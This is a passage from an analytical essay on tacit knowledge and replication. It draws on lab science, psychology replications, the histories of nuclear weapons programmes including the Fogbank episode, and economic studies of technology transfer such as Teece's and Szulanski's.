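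This was a reasonable basis for trust, but trusting a wrong result keeps people working on something that can't succeed. The sapphire result was fairly safe to trust because accidental errors nearly always lower Q. Collins argues that people who want to repeat a result need to know how hard it is as well as whether it is true. For example, someone who expected to learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off for several minutes and conclude that bicycles were a hoax.

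This is why he proposed that scientists report how many attempts a result took. The idea came from his work with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone on the skills of veterinary surgeons. In his made-up example, a run takes a day at first and about two hours later on. Experienced experimenters would then typically need seven runs, or about 14 hours, for a job that had first taken 165 days of runs.

Such a report would take only a few lines. Collins thinks that scientists leave these details out because admitting to difficulty looks like weakness, and papers conventionally make experiments sound effortless. Even with the figures, a group that had never succeeded couldn't tell whether it lacked skill or a decent sample, because twenty failed suspensions with a bad crystal look much like twenty failures by beginners.

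### Two laboratories and the same breast cells

In the sapphire case, the Glasgow group changed several habits at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes how two American cancer laboratories, led by Mina Bissell on the west coast and Kornelia Polyak on the east, got different results when they sorted the same kind of human breast cells. The laboratories were collaborating, so neither had a reason to conceal anything. Unlike the Glasgow group, they were able to trace their problem to a single step.

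In fluorescence-activated cell sorting (FACS), researchers attach glowing antibodies to marker molecules on the surface of cells, and a machine separates the cells by how brightly they glow. Researchers first have to break the tissue into single cells with enzymes. Hines and colleagues traced the disagreement to how each laboratory moved the tissue during this stage. One stirred it vigorously and the other rocked it gently, and neither had thought the difference worth mentioning.

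The way a laboratory digests tissue is likely to affect its results. *Of Mice and Women*, an article on breast stem cells, warns that digestion can last from 8 to 15 hours and that the enzymes may cut off the markers used to sort the cells. Cells that had plenty of a marker in the body could then look as if they had little. A laboratory that digests tissue differently may therefore sort a different population of cells, even if it copies everything else exactly.

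In Collins's terms, the stirring had been unrecognised knowledge. Adding it to a protocol takes one line, but somebody first had to work out that it was missing. The same stage caused trouble in work on mouse tissue. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports that a slow overnight digestion was easy to adopt and gave consistent results, whereas several published fast methods released very few of the desired cells. The researchers concluded only that good results with the fast methods were harder to get without every detail from the original authors, not that the methods were faulty. A laboratory in a hurry may therefore do better with a slower technique that is easier to copy.

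Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*, argued from similar experience that a push to check published findings could unfairly damage careful scientists. She wrote that people had always managed to reproduce her laboratory's data when they took time and paid attention to experimental conditions. Her warning has some force when copyists lack the necessary information. Offord, in *Study Finds Reproducibility Issues in High-Impact Cancer Papers*, reports that an eight-year project to repeat findings from more than 50 prominent papers struggled to get enough information even to carry out most of the experiments. But an author could blame any failure on how the copyist did the experiment. That explanation becomes convincing when somebody finds the detail that caused the failure, as Hines and colleagues did.

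According to a post on a BMJ blog, John Crabbe and colleagues had three laboratories run the same behavioural tests on mice from the same breeders, with the same housing and protocol, but the results still differed between laboratories. Three laboratories studying worm lifespan were more successful. In a commentary quoted in the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*, their leaders report that they almost eliminated systematic differences after more than a year of pilot experiments and discussion "in excruciating detail". Patrick Phillips, who led the University of Oregon laboratory, said that they had written hundreds of pages of procedures. Those pages came out of long cooperation among experts who could question one another, an opportunity that the reader of an ordinary paper doesn't have.

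### Repeating experiments in psychology

Psychologists now deliberately repeat one another's experiments, and their work shows how well written descriptions guide people trying to follow them exactly. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 replication projects, mostly in psychology, that Dutch research funders had paid for. They interviewed the leaders of all 16 and about 20 other researchers, and observed the work in six projects that were still running.

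Many of the psychologists had expected an easy job. One thought she would only have to transfer the tasks to a new version of the software. Another said there would be no room for creativity because she had to do everything by the book, but then she read the instructions differently each time. Many had to consult the original authors. One researcher, who thought the paper she was repeating was well written, said her team could not have reproduced even the analysis without talking to the people who had done it. Yet an analysis, unlike the handling of equipment, consists of decisions that somebody could have written down.

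The replicators tried to do better for their own readers by putting detailed protocols, materials and data online, but these were not always enough. A laboratory manager who took part in several large joint replications had to ask the people who wrote the protocols for clarification, and for one study he arranged a video meeting to go through the text with them. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and Rietzschel had observed earlier, in *Informal Laboratory Practices in Psychology*, that method sections may leave out informal practices that matter to anyone repeating the work.

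Some of the missing skill lay in how the experimenter behaved. In one experiment, an assistant had to put participants under stress by being strict and cold. She found this difficult at first and learned it by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants, so that they would know how it felt. In another project, an assistant had to learn to use an eye tracker, a device that records where people look. Her instructions were to practise on a roommate, get a feeling for it and stay calm, since a nervous operator would make the participant nervous too. She also received three telephone numbers in case it went wrong. What the first assistant learned from her supervisor's example is ostensive knowledge, but both assistants also needed practice, which suggests a somatic element.

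Many psychologists agree in advance on what will count as a successful replication, because they have no obvious sign of success like a beam of light. They do this as part of preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data. Setting and applying the criteria still takes judgement. In one project, the original study had reported that 98 per cent of participants behaved as predicted. The replicators argued over whether to require 75 per cent or 50 per cent, and the advocate of 50 gave way partly because the others thought reviewers would prefer the stricter figure. In a project with several laboratories, some members of the team later decided that their criteria had been too strict and that the experiment had worked in every laboratory, while another insisted on keeping the result given by the registered criteria.

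A failed replication in psychology is weak evidence that the replicators lacked skill, because it can have other causes. One original experiment had only eight participants in each group, so its result might have been a fluke. In another project, a finding reappeared when the team used the old method of analysis but not when it used a newer one the researchers considered better. The meaning of an experiment can also change with time. One team had to make new videos because the originals, which had once caused stress, now struck people as comical.

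*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* looks for the effect of skill across many experiments, using data from a large project that repeated published psychology studies. Before the project began, its organisers rated how much expertise each replication would require. The paper reports that most replications requiring moderate or high expertise found effects close to zero, while a small group found medium or large ones. Replications requiring little or no expertise did not divide in this way, although the original results had looked alike in both sets. This pattern would be expected if most teams lacked a skill that a few had, and the paper presents it as preliminary. It could equally have arisen if the demanding experiments had originally produced more false results. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the same demanding experiments with two sets of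 teams, only one of them trained by the original experimenters.

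## Nuclear weapons programmes as a test of written knowledge

Early nuclear weapons programmes allow a rough version of that comparison. Soviet designers worked from documents a spy had supplied, British designers had worked alongside the Americans, and French designers had neither advantage. Success was also easier to recognise than in psychology, because a test usually made clear whether a bomb worked.

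In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons designers depend on tacit as well as explicit knowledge, and that tacit knowledge can die out. This challenged the usual assumption that people who have the physics, the drawings and the necessary material can build a weapon. On that assumption, nobody could ever "uninvent" nuclear weapons, since much of the explicit knowledge was already public. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the growth of the first weapons laboratory, interviews with later designers, and the record of the countries that built weapons afterwards.

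### The people Los Alamos needed

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. That autumn his colleague John Manley drew up the first plan for the laboratory, with space for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

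The physicists had some reason to expect an easy job. By April 1943 they understood the basic idea well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought anyone could see how to make the bomb once the factories had produced the material.

The laboratory's planners had underestimated the practical work. The laboratory had to design and test equipment that they had expected to get from the armed forces. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling tiny samples. A group of women, many of them married to the scientists, spent weeks doing the calculations on mechanical calculators, with one woman adding, another multiplying and another cubing. The laboratory's physicists approached one problem outside their usual field too formally and mathematically,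 and they got most of their physical understanding of it from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British scientist with long experience of similar problems.

American physicists should perhaps have been less surprised. According to Dennis, early attempts to build a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, often failed without the help of one of the inventor's students, even though the inventor's group had published many papers. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a graduate of the inventor's laboratory when he decided to build one in Washington. Dennis also points out that the recruits of the 1940s had useful skills they had not been taught at university. Almost every technically minded American man of that generation had built and modified his own radio, so he could solder and find faults.

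The growth of Los Alamos does not prove that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. The laboratory grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium there instead of elsewhere. Its scientists also lacked facts. In the spring of 1944 they discovered that one of their materials had an unexpected property, and in July they had to abandon a design they had been counting on. That delay belongs to U, the understanding time, and a better theory or an earlier measurement would have shortened it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the missing practical knowledge could have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists hadn't learned. They thought the historical record suggested otherwise, but the historians who compiled it had been asking different questions.

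### Judgement that takes ten years to acquire

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. They asked only about unclassified matters and sought no details of particular weapons. Most interviewees came from Los Alamos or Livermore, a second American laboratory that opened in California in 1952.

By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines, so they were as well placed as any experts to turn their skill into code. But they said that even their best programs were approximations that left out major parts of the physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's energy came within 25 per cent of it. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served mainly to check the scientists' understanding and their programs, rather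 than to try out a weapon.

Designers therefore relied on judgement, by which they meant a feel for what would work and which parts of a program to trust. They estimated that a newcomer with a background in relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

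Some of this judgement was collective. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues for checking, and no design went into production without intensive review. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals. Designers also had to use judgement during manufacture. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a component, a designer had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore was handling 150 to 200 such enquiries a month for each type of weapon.

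All this evidence is expert testimony, and the designers had a strong interest in showing that tacit knowledge mattered, because they could then argue that only further nuclear tests would keep their judgement sound. Congress suspended testing in 1992. The following May, the energy secretary invited the laboratories' directors and scientific advisers to a two-day meeting to make their case for more tests, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony was part of the campaign against a test ban. But they say that neither the few staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge.

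That reply is fairly convincing about whether judgement mattered, but it doesn't establish how much judgement a beginner needs. Nearly all the people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small changes could have large effects. The two researchers say this experience may not apply to simpler weapons. The ten years may also reflect how a large laboratory trains and promotes people. A designer who had to wait for a place on the test schedule would have learned more slowly than one who could test more often.

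### The countries that came later

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that every later programme apparently took longer than the first. If explicit knowledge were enough, the later programmes should have been much quicker, particularly those with detailed information about an American bomb. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, some of which are approximate.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | Significant personal contact with earlier designers | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb test |
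|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | 3 |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had belonged to the British group at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than continuing with his own team's design. He asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Engineering was the hardest part, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer became Khariton's deputy to take charge of it.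 Some of the repetition may have been a precaution against mistakes or deliberate traps in the stolen documents, rather than time spent recovering missing skills.

Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, Fuchs among them. They had to leave their written records behind when they went home, so they helped compile a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare the British project "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components clearly, but there were many that none of them knew how to make. Planners in 1944 had imagined a post-war atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the design for safety and never produced the exact copy they had intended.

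French designers apparently worked out their weapon's design themselves. In 1957 their project employed more than 750 people, not counting those who produced the material, and the number tripled within two years. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but its weapons specialists revealed so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

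Pakistan may have had the most complete instructions of any country. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a test, and that Pakistan's engineers still needed several years to master it. Dennis, who relies on press reports for this case, adds that China supplied enough material for two bombs, and he judges that the gift hardly speeded up the programme. If these accounts are correct, they are strong evidence that a proven design is not enough. But secret programmes leave few reliable records, and MacKenzie and Spinardi treat such cases cautiously.

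The table does not show that personal contact saved time. Britain, the only later country with a "yes" for personal contact, took a year longer than the Soviet Union. It had fewer resources for producing the material, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority. A comparison of five countries cannot separate the effect of contact from the effects of money and urgency.

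Every country in the table had to produce its material as well as design a weapon, and production was usually by far the larger job. At the peak, 45,000 people were building a single American production site. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they can't tell how long design alone would have taken a country that already had the material, and they rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon". The figures in the table do not measure P, the practice time, because they also include construction, industrial training and political delay.

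The Livermore case avoids this problem because the laboratory could draw on the national stock of material. Its staff also had access to the documents at Los Alamos, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the two laboratories made working together difficult. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

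Dennis uses this episode to illustrate that classified documents give little help to people who have never built a weapon. However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first tests tried out a new idea that experienced designers might also have failed with. The episode would be better evidence if Livermore had tried to repeat a Los Alamos design and failed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that, as far as anyone knows, every other country's first test succeeded. This counts against their argument, because some of those tests should have failed if the designers had badly lacked skill. Countries may have put off their first test until they were confident, since the material had cost so much that it made sense to spend heavily on making sure the weapon would work. A lack of skill would then have meant extra years and staff instead of failed tests. This explanation is plausible,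 but it makes the argument harder to test, because both a failure and a slow success would count as evidence of missing skill.

Hydrogen bombs fit the argument less well. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, only France took longer than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step than for building an atomic bomb. The Americans had also lost time because they doubted for years that a hydrogen bomb was possible, while every later team knew that it was. The same had happened on a smaller scale with the atomic bomb. France's leaders had thought that only a superpower could build one until the British test of 1952 changed their minds.

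Iraq's attempt is the most informative about whether a country can buy the skills it lacks, because international inspectors examined the programme closely after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had plenty of money, a large technical workforce and ample computing power. Its scientists had searched the literature thoroughly, and Western companies had sold them much of the equipment they wanted. After about fifteen years they still had no weapon. One assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote identifies a "lack of skilled personnel" as the programme's critical weakness. That shortage was only part of the reason Iraq failed, because Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had forced the Iraqis to concentrate on a harder way of producing material for a bomb.

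### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. Documents and museum pieces would survive, but they wrote in The Independent that anyone who wanted the weapons back would face a learning process much like the original invention. They expected this to be much harder than people commonly thought, but still possible. The new designers would be encouraged to persist by knowing that the weapons could be built, and they could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry and conventional weapons work. A country might also settle for cruder weapons than the existing ones. Nobody had tried this, so MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that it would take much less skill.

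The idea has had some influence on thinking about disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the "unmaking" of a country's nuclear weapons complex as the unravelling of a network of materials, skills and institutions, a process that includes the erosion of tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that the existing nuclear powers might lose their knowledge by accident once they stopped testing. Older staff told them about a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. As senior people left, those who remained trusted their computer programs more and more. When testing resumed, one test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. This shows how confidence can grow when nothing checks it. It is weaker evidence that skill had been lost, since the designers may never have understood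 ageing properly.

The end of American testing in 1992 provided a longer trial. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a chapter by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes worry among the staff. Scientists joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. One senior engineer wondered whether younger colleagues could carry out a test if required, and asked the anthropologist how to "save a dying culture". Nevertheless, the chapter concludes that nuclear weapons had not been uninvented. Nearly fifteen years after the tests ended, the weapons programmes were "remarkably healthy", even though many of the most experienced people had left. They spent several billion dollars a year on experiments and simulation, and the laboratories still certified all seven types of weapon every year. The chapter attributes this resilience largely to the community's shared identity and its belief that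 the work still mattered.

Its author worked for Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories. The evidence is mainly about confidence. People can go on certifying a weapon after they have lost some of the ability to judge it, and before 1992 a test would have exposed that loss. In 1993, when Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future, one of them said that the "scary part" was how many people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

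Gusterson compared nuclear tests at Livermore to initiation rites, because a young designer had to commit to a prediction in front of colleagues and then found out whether it was right. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) describes a generation that had to train without this experience, using simulations, records of old tests and the advice of older designers. Trainees can still discover that they have misjudged an old test, but this can't teach them about a problem that never arose in one. Gusterson's account supports MacKenzie and Spinardi more strongly than the Los Alamos chapter does, though it describes a decline in training, not a failure to do the job.

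Sims (2007) objected that the uninvention argument focuses too much on a few dozen designers. The knowledge behind a nuclear weapon is spread over many specialties, and in his view it changes rather than vanishes as people take up new problems. A metallurgist who stops making new parts and starts studying how old ones age will lose some skills and gain others. If he is right, losing one group of experts does less damage than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared. But the changed knowledge may no longer suit the old job, so Sims's objection leaves open whether the newer specialists could make what their predecessors made.

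Nobody has tested the uninvention thesis in its original form, which requires weapons work to stop completely for decades. The American laboratories have worked on weapons continuously since 1992, with generous budgets. A better test is a particular job that stopped.

### Losing and recovering Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the production facility. In 2000 the government began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed Fogbank again.

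In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in them. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The NNSA knew about the problem from the start and allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant. It also considered a substitute that would be easier to make, but rejected it partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

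The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went on solving the production problems, though the full sum is often cited as the cost of the lost knowledge. Another $23 million paid for developing a substitute, and $24 million kept the assembly plant ready while it waited.

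GAO mainly blamed poor management, noting that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group, also argued that the report showed mismanagement rather than a shortage of technical expertise. Both are right that opening the plant on time might have prevented the delay to the warhead, but the NNSA would still have needed time to relearn the process. It had planned two years for this because the knowledge was missing.

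In official answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA maintained that it never lost "the recipe" and had met only the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch. It admitted, however, that the retirement of experienced staff had made the work harder. Los Alamos, one of the agency's laboratories, nevertheless described the knowledge as lost in the title of an article it published the same year, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

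That article traced the trouble to an impurity that Fogbank turned out to need. The original process had contained it by chance, and the modern one did not. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary from a group that monitors the weapons laboratories, summed up the explanation as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so this was unrecognised knowledge in Collins's sense, and interviewing them before they retired would not have revealed it directly. Part of the delay was therefore again U, because the new team had to discover why the old process had worked.

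According to the Center, the NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. The plant had opened in about March 2006, so relearning took about the two years the agency had originally allowed, in addition to earlier work in a pilot plant. This is one of the few cases in which the time needed to recover a skill can be estimated, but it concerns a single material, made by a wealthy organisation that had made it before. Nukewatch, which opposed new weapons, recalls that supporters had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to build a new type of warhead. The group concluded that the government had only needed to give production some priority.

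Better records can make such gaps less serious. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how its staff use the files of the closed Rocky Flats plant, which had made thousands of plutonium cores and documented every process in detail. The laboratory says the files have improved its decisions and results, but it does not suggest that anyone could make the cores from the files alone.

### What newcomers have managed without help

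The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, which began at Livermore in 1964. The laboratory asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. Two worked on it at first, and three took part altogether. By 1967 they had produced a design on paper that experienced designers considered credible.

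This result counts against treating the ten-year training period as a minimum, because three able beginners reached a respectable first design in less than a third of that time. But they built nothing, and they had help that a real newcomer would lack. They could describe an experiment to the laboratory, where specialists worked out the probable result and sent it to them, so they needed neither the apparatus nor the skill to run it. In the terms used earlier, the exercise showed that U could be short for a small group with good textbooks, but it left out almost all of P.

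*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines countries' efforts to build gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes of uranium. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, among them Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He believes that many or most developing countries could now assemble the same resources.

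Kemp argues that technology was once a barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved around it, so tools and skills that were once exceptional became common. His findings do not directly contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's, because he studied a way of producing material and they studied weapon design. Most of the countries he lists never built a weapon. But his work undermines any general claim that a newcomer must learn from someone who has already succeeded. It also suggests that measurements of P go out of date, because a job that required rare skills in 1950 may need only ordinary ones thirty years later, even if nobody has written down anything new about it.

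Kemp still thinks that one part, knowing how to run a research and development programme, is difficult. In his view, domestic political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Dennis reached a similar view of Libya. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used it. He notes that Libya had already bought sophisticated conventional weapons that its armed forces couldn't operate. Knowing how to run a large technical project is mostly collective tacit knowledge, and neither Kemp nor Dennis thinks that a country can obtain it by buying equipment.

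Dennis calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He thinks that a country with enough time and money and a civilian nuclear power programme will be hard to stop if it makes weapons a priority, and he gives North Korea as an example. He values the delay because other governments can use it for diplomacy or economic pressure. He does not estimate how long it lasts, and a figure cannot be worked out from the histories of these programmes because politics and the production of nuclear material also affected their pace.

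## What it costs to move know-how between firms and factories

Companies that open factories abroad leave better figures than weapons programmes do, because they keep accounts and can tell when a plant is working properly. Economists have used these figures, together with surveys of managers, to estimate transfer costs, which are the costs of getting a known technology working at a new site, excluding the hardware.

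### Transfers between willing partners

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, examined 26 projects in which companies moved a manufacturing technology from one country to another. He measured the cost of a transfer as the value of the resources needed to make it succeed. According to Eric von Hippel's *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Teece counted the expense of passing on and absorbing knowledge about organisation, operations, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but left out knowledge already contained in the machinery, blueprints and technical specifications.

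Transfer costs averaged 19 per cent of a project's total cost and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. The two sides were cooperating fully, so these costs didn't come from overcoming secrecy. But they include teaching procedures that were already written down or could have been, so the average is closer to an upper limit on the cost of tacit knowledge than to an estimate of it, at least for projects that companies completed.

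Teece also found that the cost fell as a company repeated a transfer. A company moving a process for the first time may not know which parts of it will cause trouble elsewhere, and each new plant reveals some of them. The saving could come from engineers getting better at starting plants, which would be a gain in tacit knowledge, or from better manuals, which would be codification, or turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge that others can use. Either would lower the cost, so we can't tell from the cost alone which one happened.

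Companies in a hurry can pay to finish sooner. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), Teece used data on 20 foreign plants built with American technology to estimate how much they would have to pay. If C is the cost of a project and t the time it takes, the elasticity of cost with respect to time is

ε = −(dC/C) / (dt/t)

With an elasticity of 1, finishing 1 per cent sooner costs about 1 per cent more. Teece found higher elasticities for technologies that nobody had used commercially before. Spending more can therefore get a plant working sooner, but the same percentage increase saves less time when the process is new. These projects included construction as well as learning, so the elasticities don't apply directly to P, the practice time. But they suggest that any estimate of P in months should be reported with the corresponding budget.

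### Imitating a product without help

A rival has to copy a product without the innovator's help. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators knew the product worked and could buy one and take it apart, but on average imitation still cost about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent as long.

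Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the remaining 70 per cent. Mansfield and his colleagues counted the full cost of bringing the imitation to market, including the factory and the marketing, which even a perfectly skilled imitator would have had to pay for. Stronger evidence comes from the roughly one in seven cases in which imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. The three economists attributed these to the innovator's technical lead, which often came from know-how built up in making related products. Patents don't disclose such know-how, and rivals had to acquire it themselves.

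Patents could also have caused some of the expense by forcing rivals to design around them. Mansfield and his colleagues estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by about 30 per cent in drugs but only 7 per cent in electronics. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) later estimated 7 to 15 per cent for electronics. Managers in the semiconductor and computer industries told them that patents gave much weaker protection than a head start and the learning curve (the fall in a producer's costs as it gains experience).

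Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, asked Swedish companies how far manuals and software could capture the manufacturing skills behind their new products (codifiability) and how easily new workers could learn those skills (teachability). The more codifiable and teachable a process was, the faster companies moved it to new sites. The time rivals took to imitate a product depended more on how common the necessary manufacturing knowledge was among them and on whether the innovator kept improving the product.

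This difference makes sense, because a good manual only helps people who are allowed to read it. Teachability may have a separate effect because a demonstration can quickly pass on ostensive knowledge, which no manual contains. However, the evidence is weakened by the possibility that managers who remembered a quick transfer concluded afterwards that the process was easy to teach.

When a process is hard to write down or teach, companies are also more likely to transfer it to a subsidiary rather than to another company. An estimate based only on technology sales between independent companies would therefore leave out many of the most difficult cases.

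### Sticky information

Von Hippel defines the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same information can therefore be sticky for one person and not for another, and an owner who charges for it makes it stickier. Von Hippel made the definition broad so that he could study the effects of stickiness whatever its cause.

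Tacitness is one reason knowledge can be sticky, or hard to transfer, but explicit knowledge can be sticky too. For example, an artist who wants to make pictures from fractals, which are intricate mathematical patterns, gets little from a program designed for mathematicians. Either somebody has to rewrite the program or the artist has to learn some mathematics, even though everything the artist needs to know is in textbooks.

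Information can also be sticky because there is too much of it. Von Hippel and his colleague Marcie Tyre traced how engineers diagnosed 27 failures in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers knew the machines and the factory staff knew the conditions, but nobody knew beforehand which conditions mattered. Work on a problem moved between the factory and the development laboratory, two to three hours apart by car, about twice on average and as many as seven times. No single fact was hard to send, but the engineers had to work on site to find out which facts they needed, so a longer questionnaire would not have replaced the trips.

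Some learning has to happen where people will use the technology. American seed companies and research stations developed hybrid corn separately for each locality, because soil, rainfall and insects differed. Users can also keep learning for years after a technology first works. The cost of maintaining one jet engine fell to 30 per cent of its initial level after a decade of use, because its users had become better at the job.

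### What blocks transfers inside a company

Gabriel Szulanski, a management scholar, often found that one unit of a company performed twice as well as another, otherwise comparable unit. Practices should be easier to move within a company than between companies, since the units have the same owner and no patents prevent them from sharing. Managers usually blamed jealousy, poor incentives or a dislike of other people's ideas. Szulanski (1996) tested these explanations in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*.

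Szulanski studied 122 transfers of 38 practices in eight large companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from procedures for developing software to ways of calculating costs, and each needed several people to work together. He sent questionnaires to the unit that already used the practice, the unit that was adopting it and a third party, and received 271 replies. The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and five aspects of difficulty, such as missed deadlines and unexpected problems after the recipient began using the practice.

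Szulanski then used canonical correlation, a method that chooses two sets of weights, a and b, so that the combined barriers match the combined difficulties as closely as possible:

maximise corr(a₁X₁ + … + a₉X₉, b₁Y₁ + … + b₅Y₅)

The best match gave a correlation of 0.87. Barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

| Barrier | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of absorptive capacity | The recipient can't recognise, take in or apply the new knowledge | 0.53 |
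| Causal ambiguity | Nobody can say exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | The two units are distant or communicate with difficulty | 0.33 |
| Recipient's lack of motivation | The recipient doesn't want the practice | 0.18 |
| Barren context | The organisation does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | The practice has no record of success | 0.09 |
| Unreliable source | The recipient doesn't trust the source's expertise | 0.09 |
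| Source's lack of motivation | The source doesn't want to help | 0.05 |
| Lack of retentive capacity | The recipient has trouble making new practices routine | −0.25 |

Recipients struggled chiefly because they couldn't use what they were getting, which was not what the managers had mostly blamed. Reluctance to share hardly mattered. Absorptive capacity depends on what the recipient already knows, so a unit with little relevant experience gets less out of the same documents and visits. The negative weight in the last row seems odd because it implies that units good at keeping to a routine had more trouble. Szulanski suggests that these units first had to unlearn their old habits, and he collected his data only four to eight months after the recipients had started using the practice.

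The ranking of the top three barriers is more reliable than their exact weights. Only 87 replies were complete enough for the main analysis. When Szulanski dropped one measure of difficulty, he could use 142 replies, and the same three barriers came first. But the sample included few failed transfers, and the data can't prove causation. People who remember a painful transfer may also tend to describe the recipient as unprepared.

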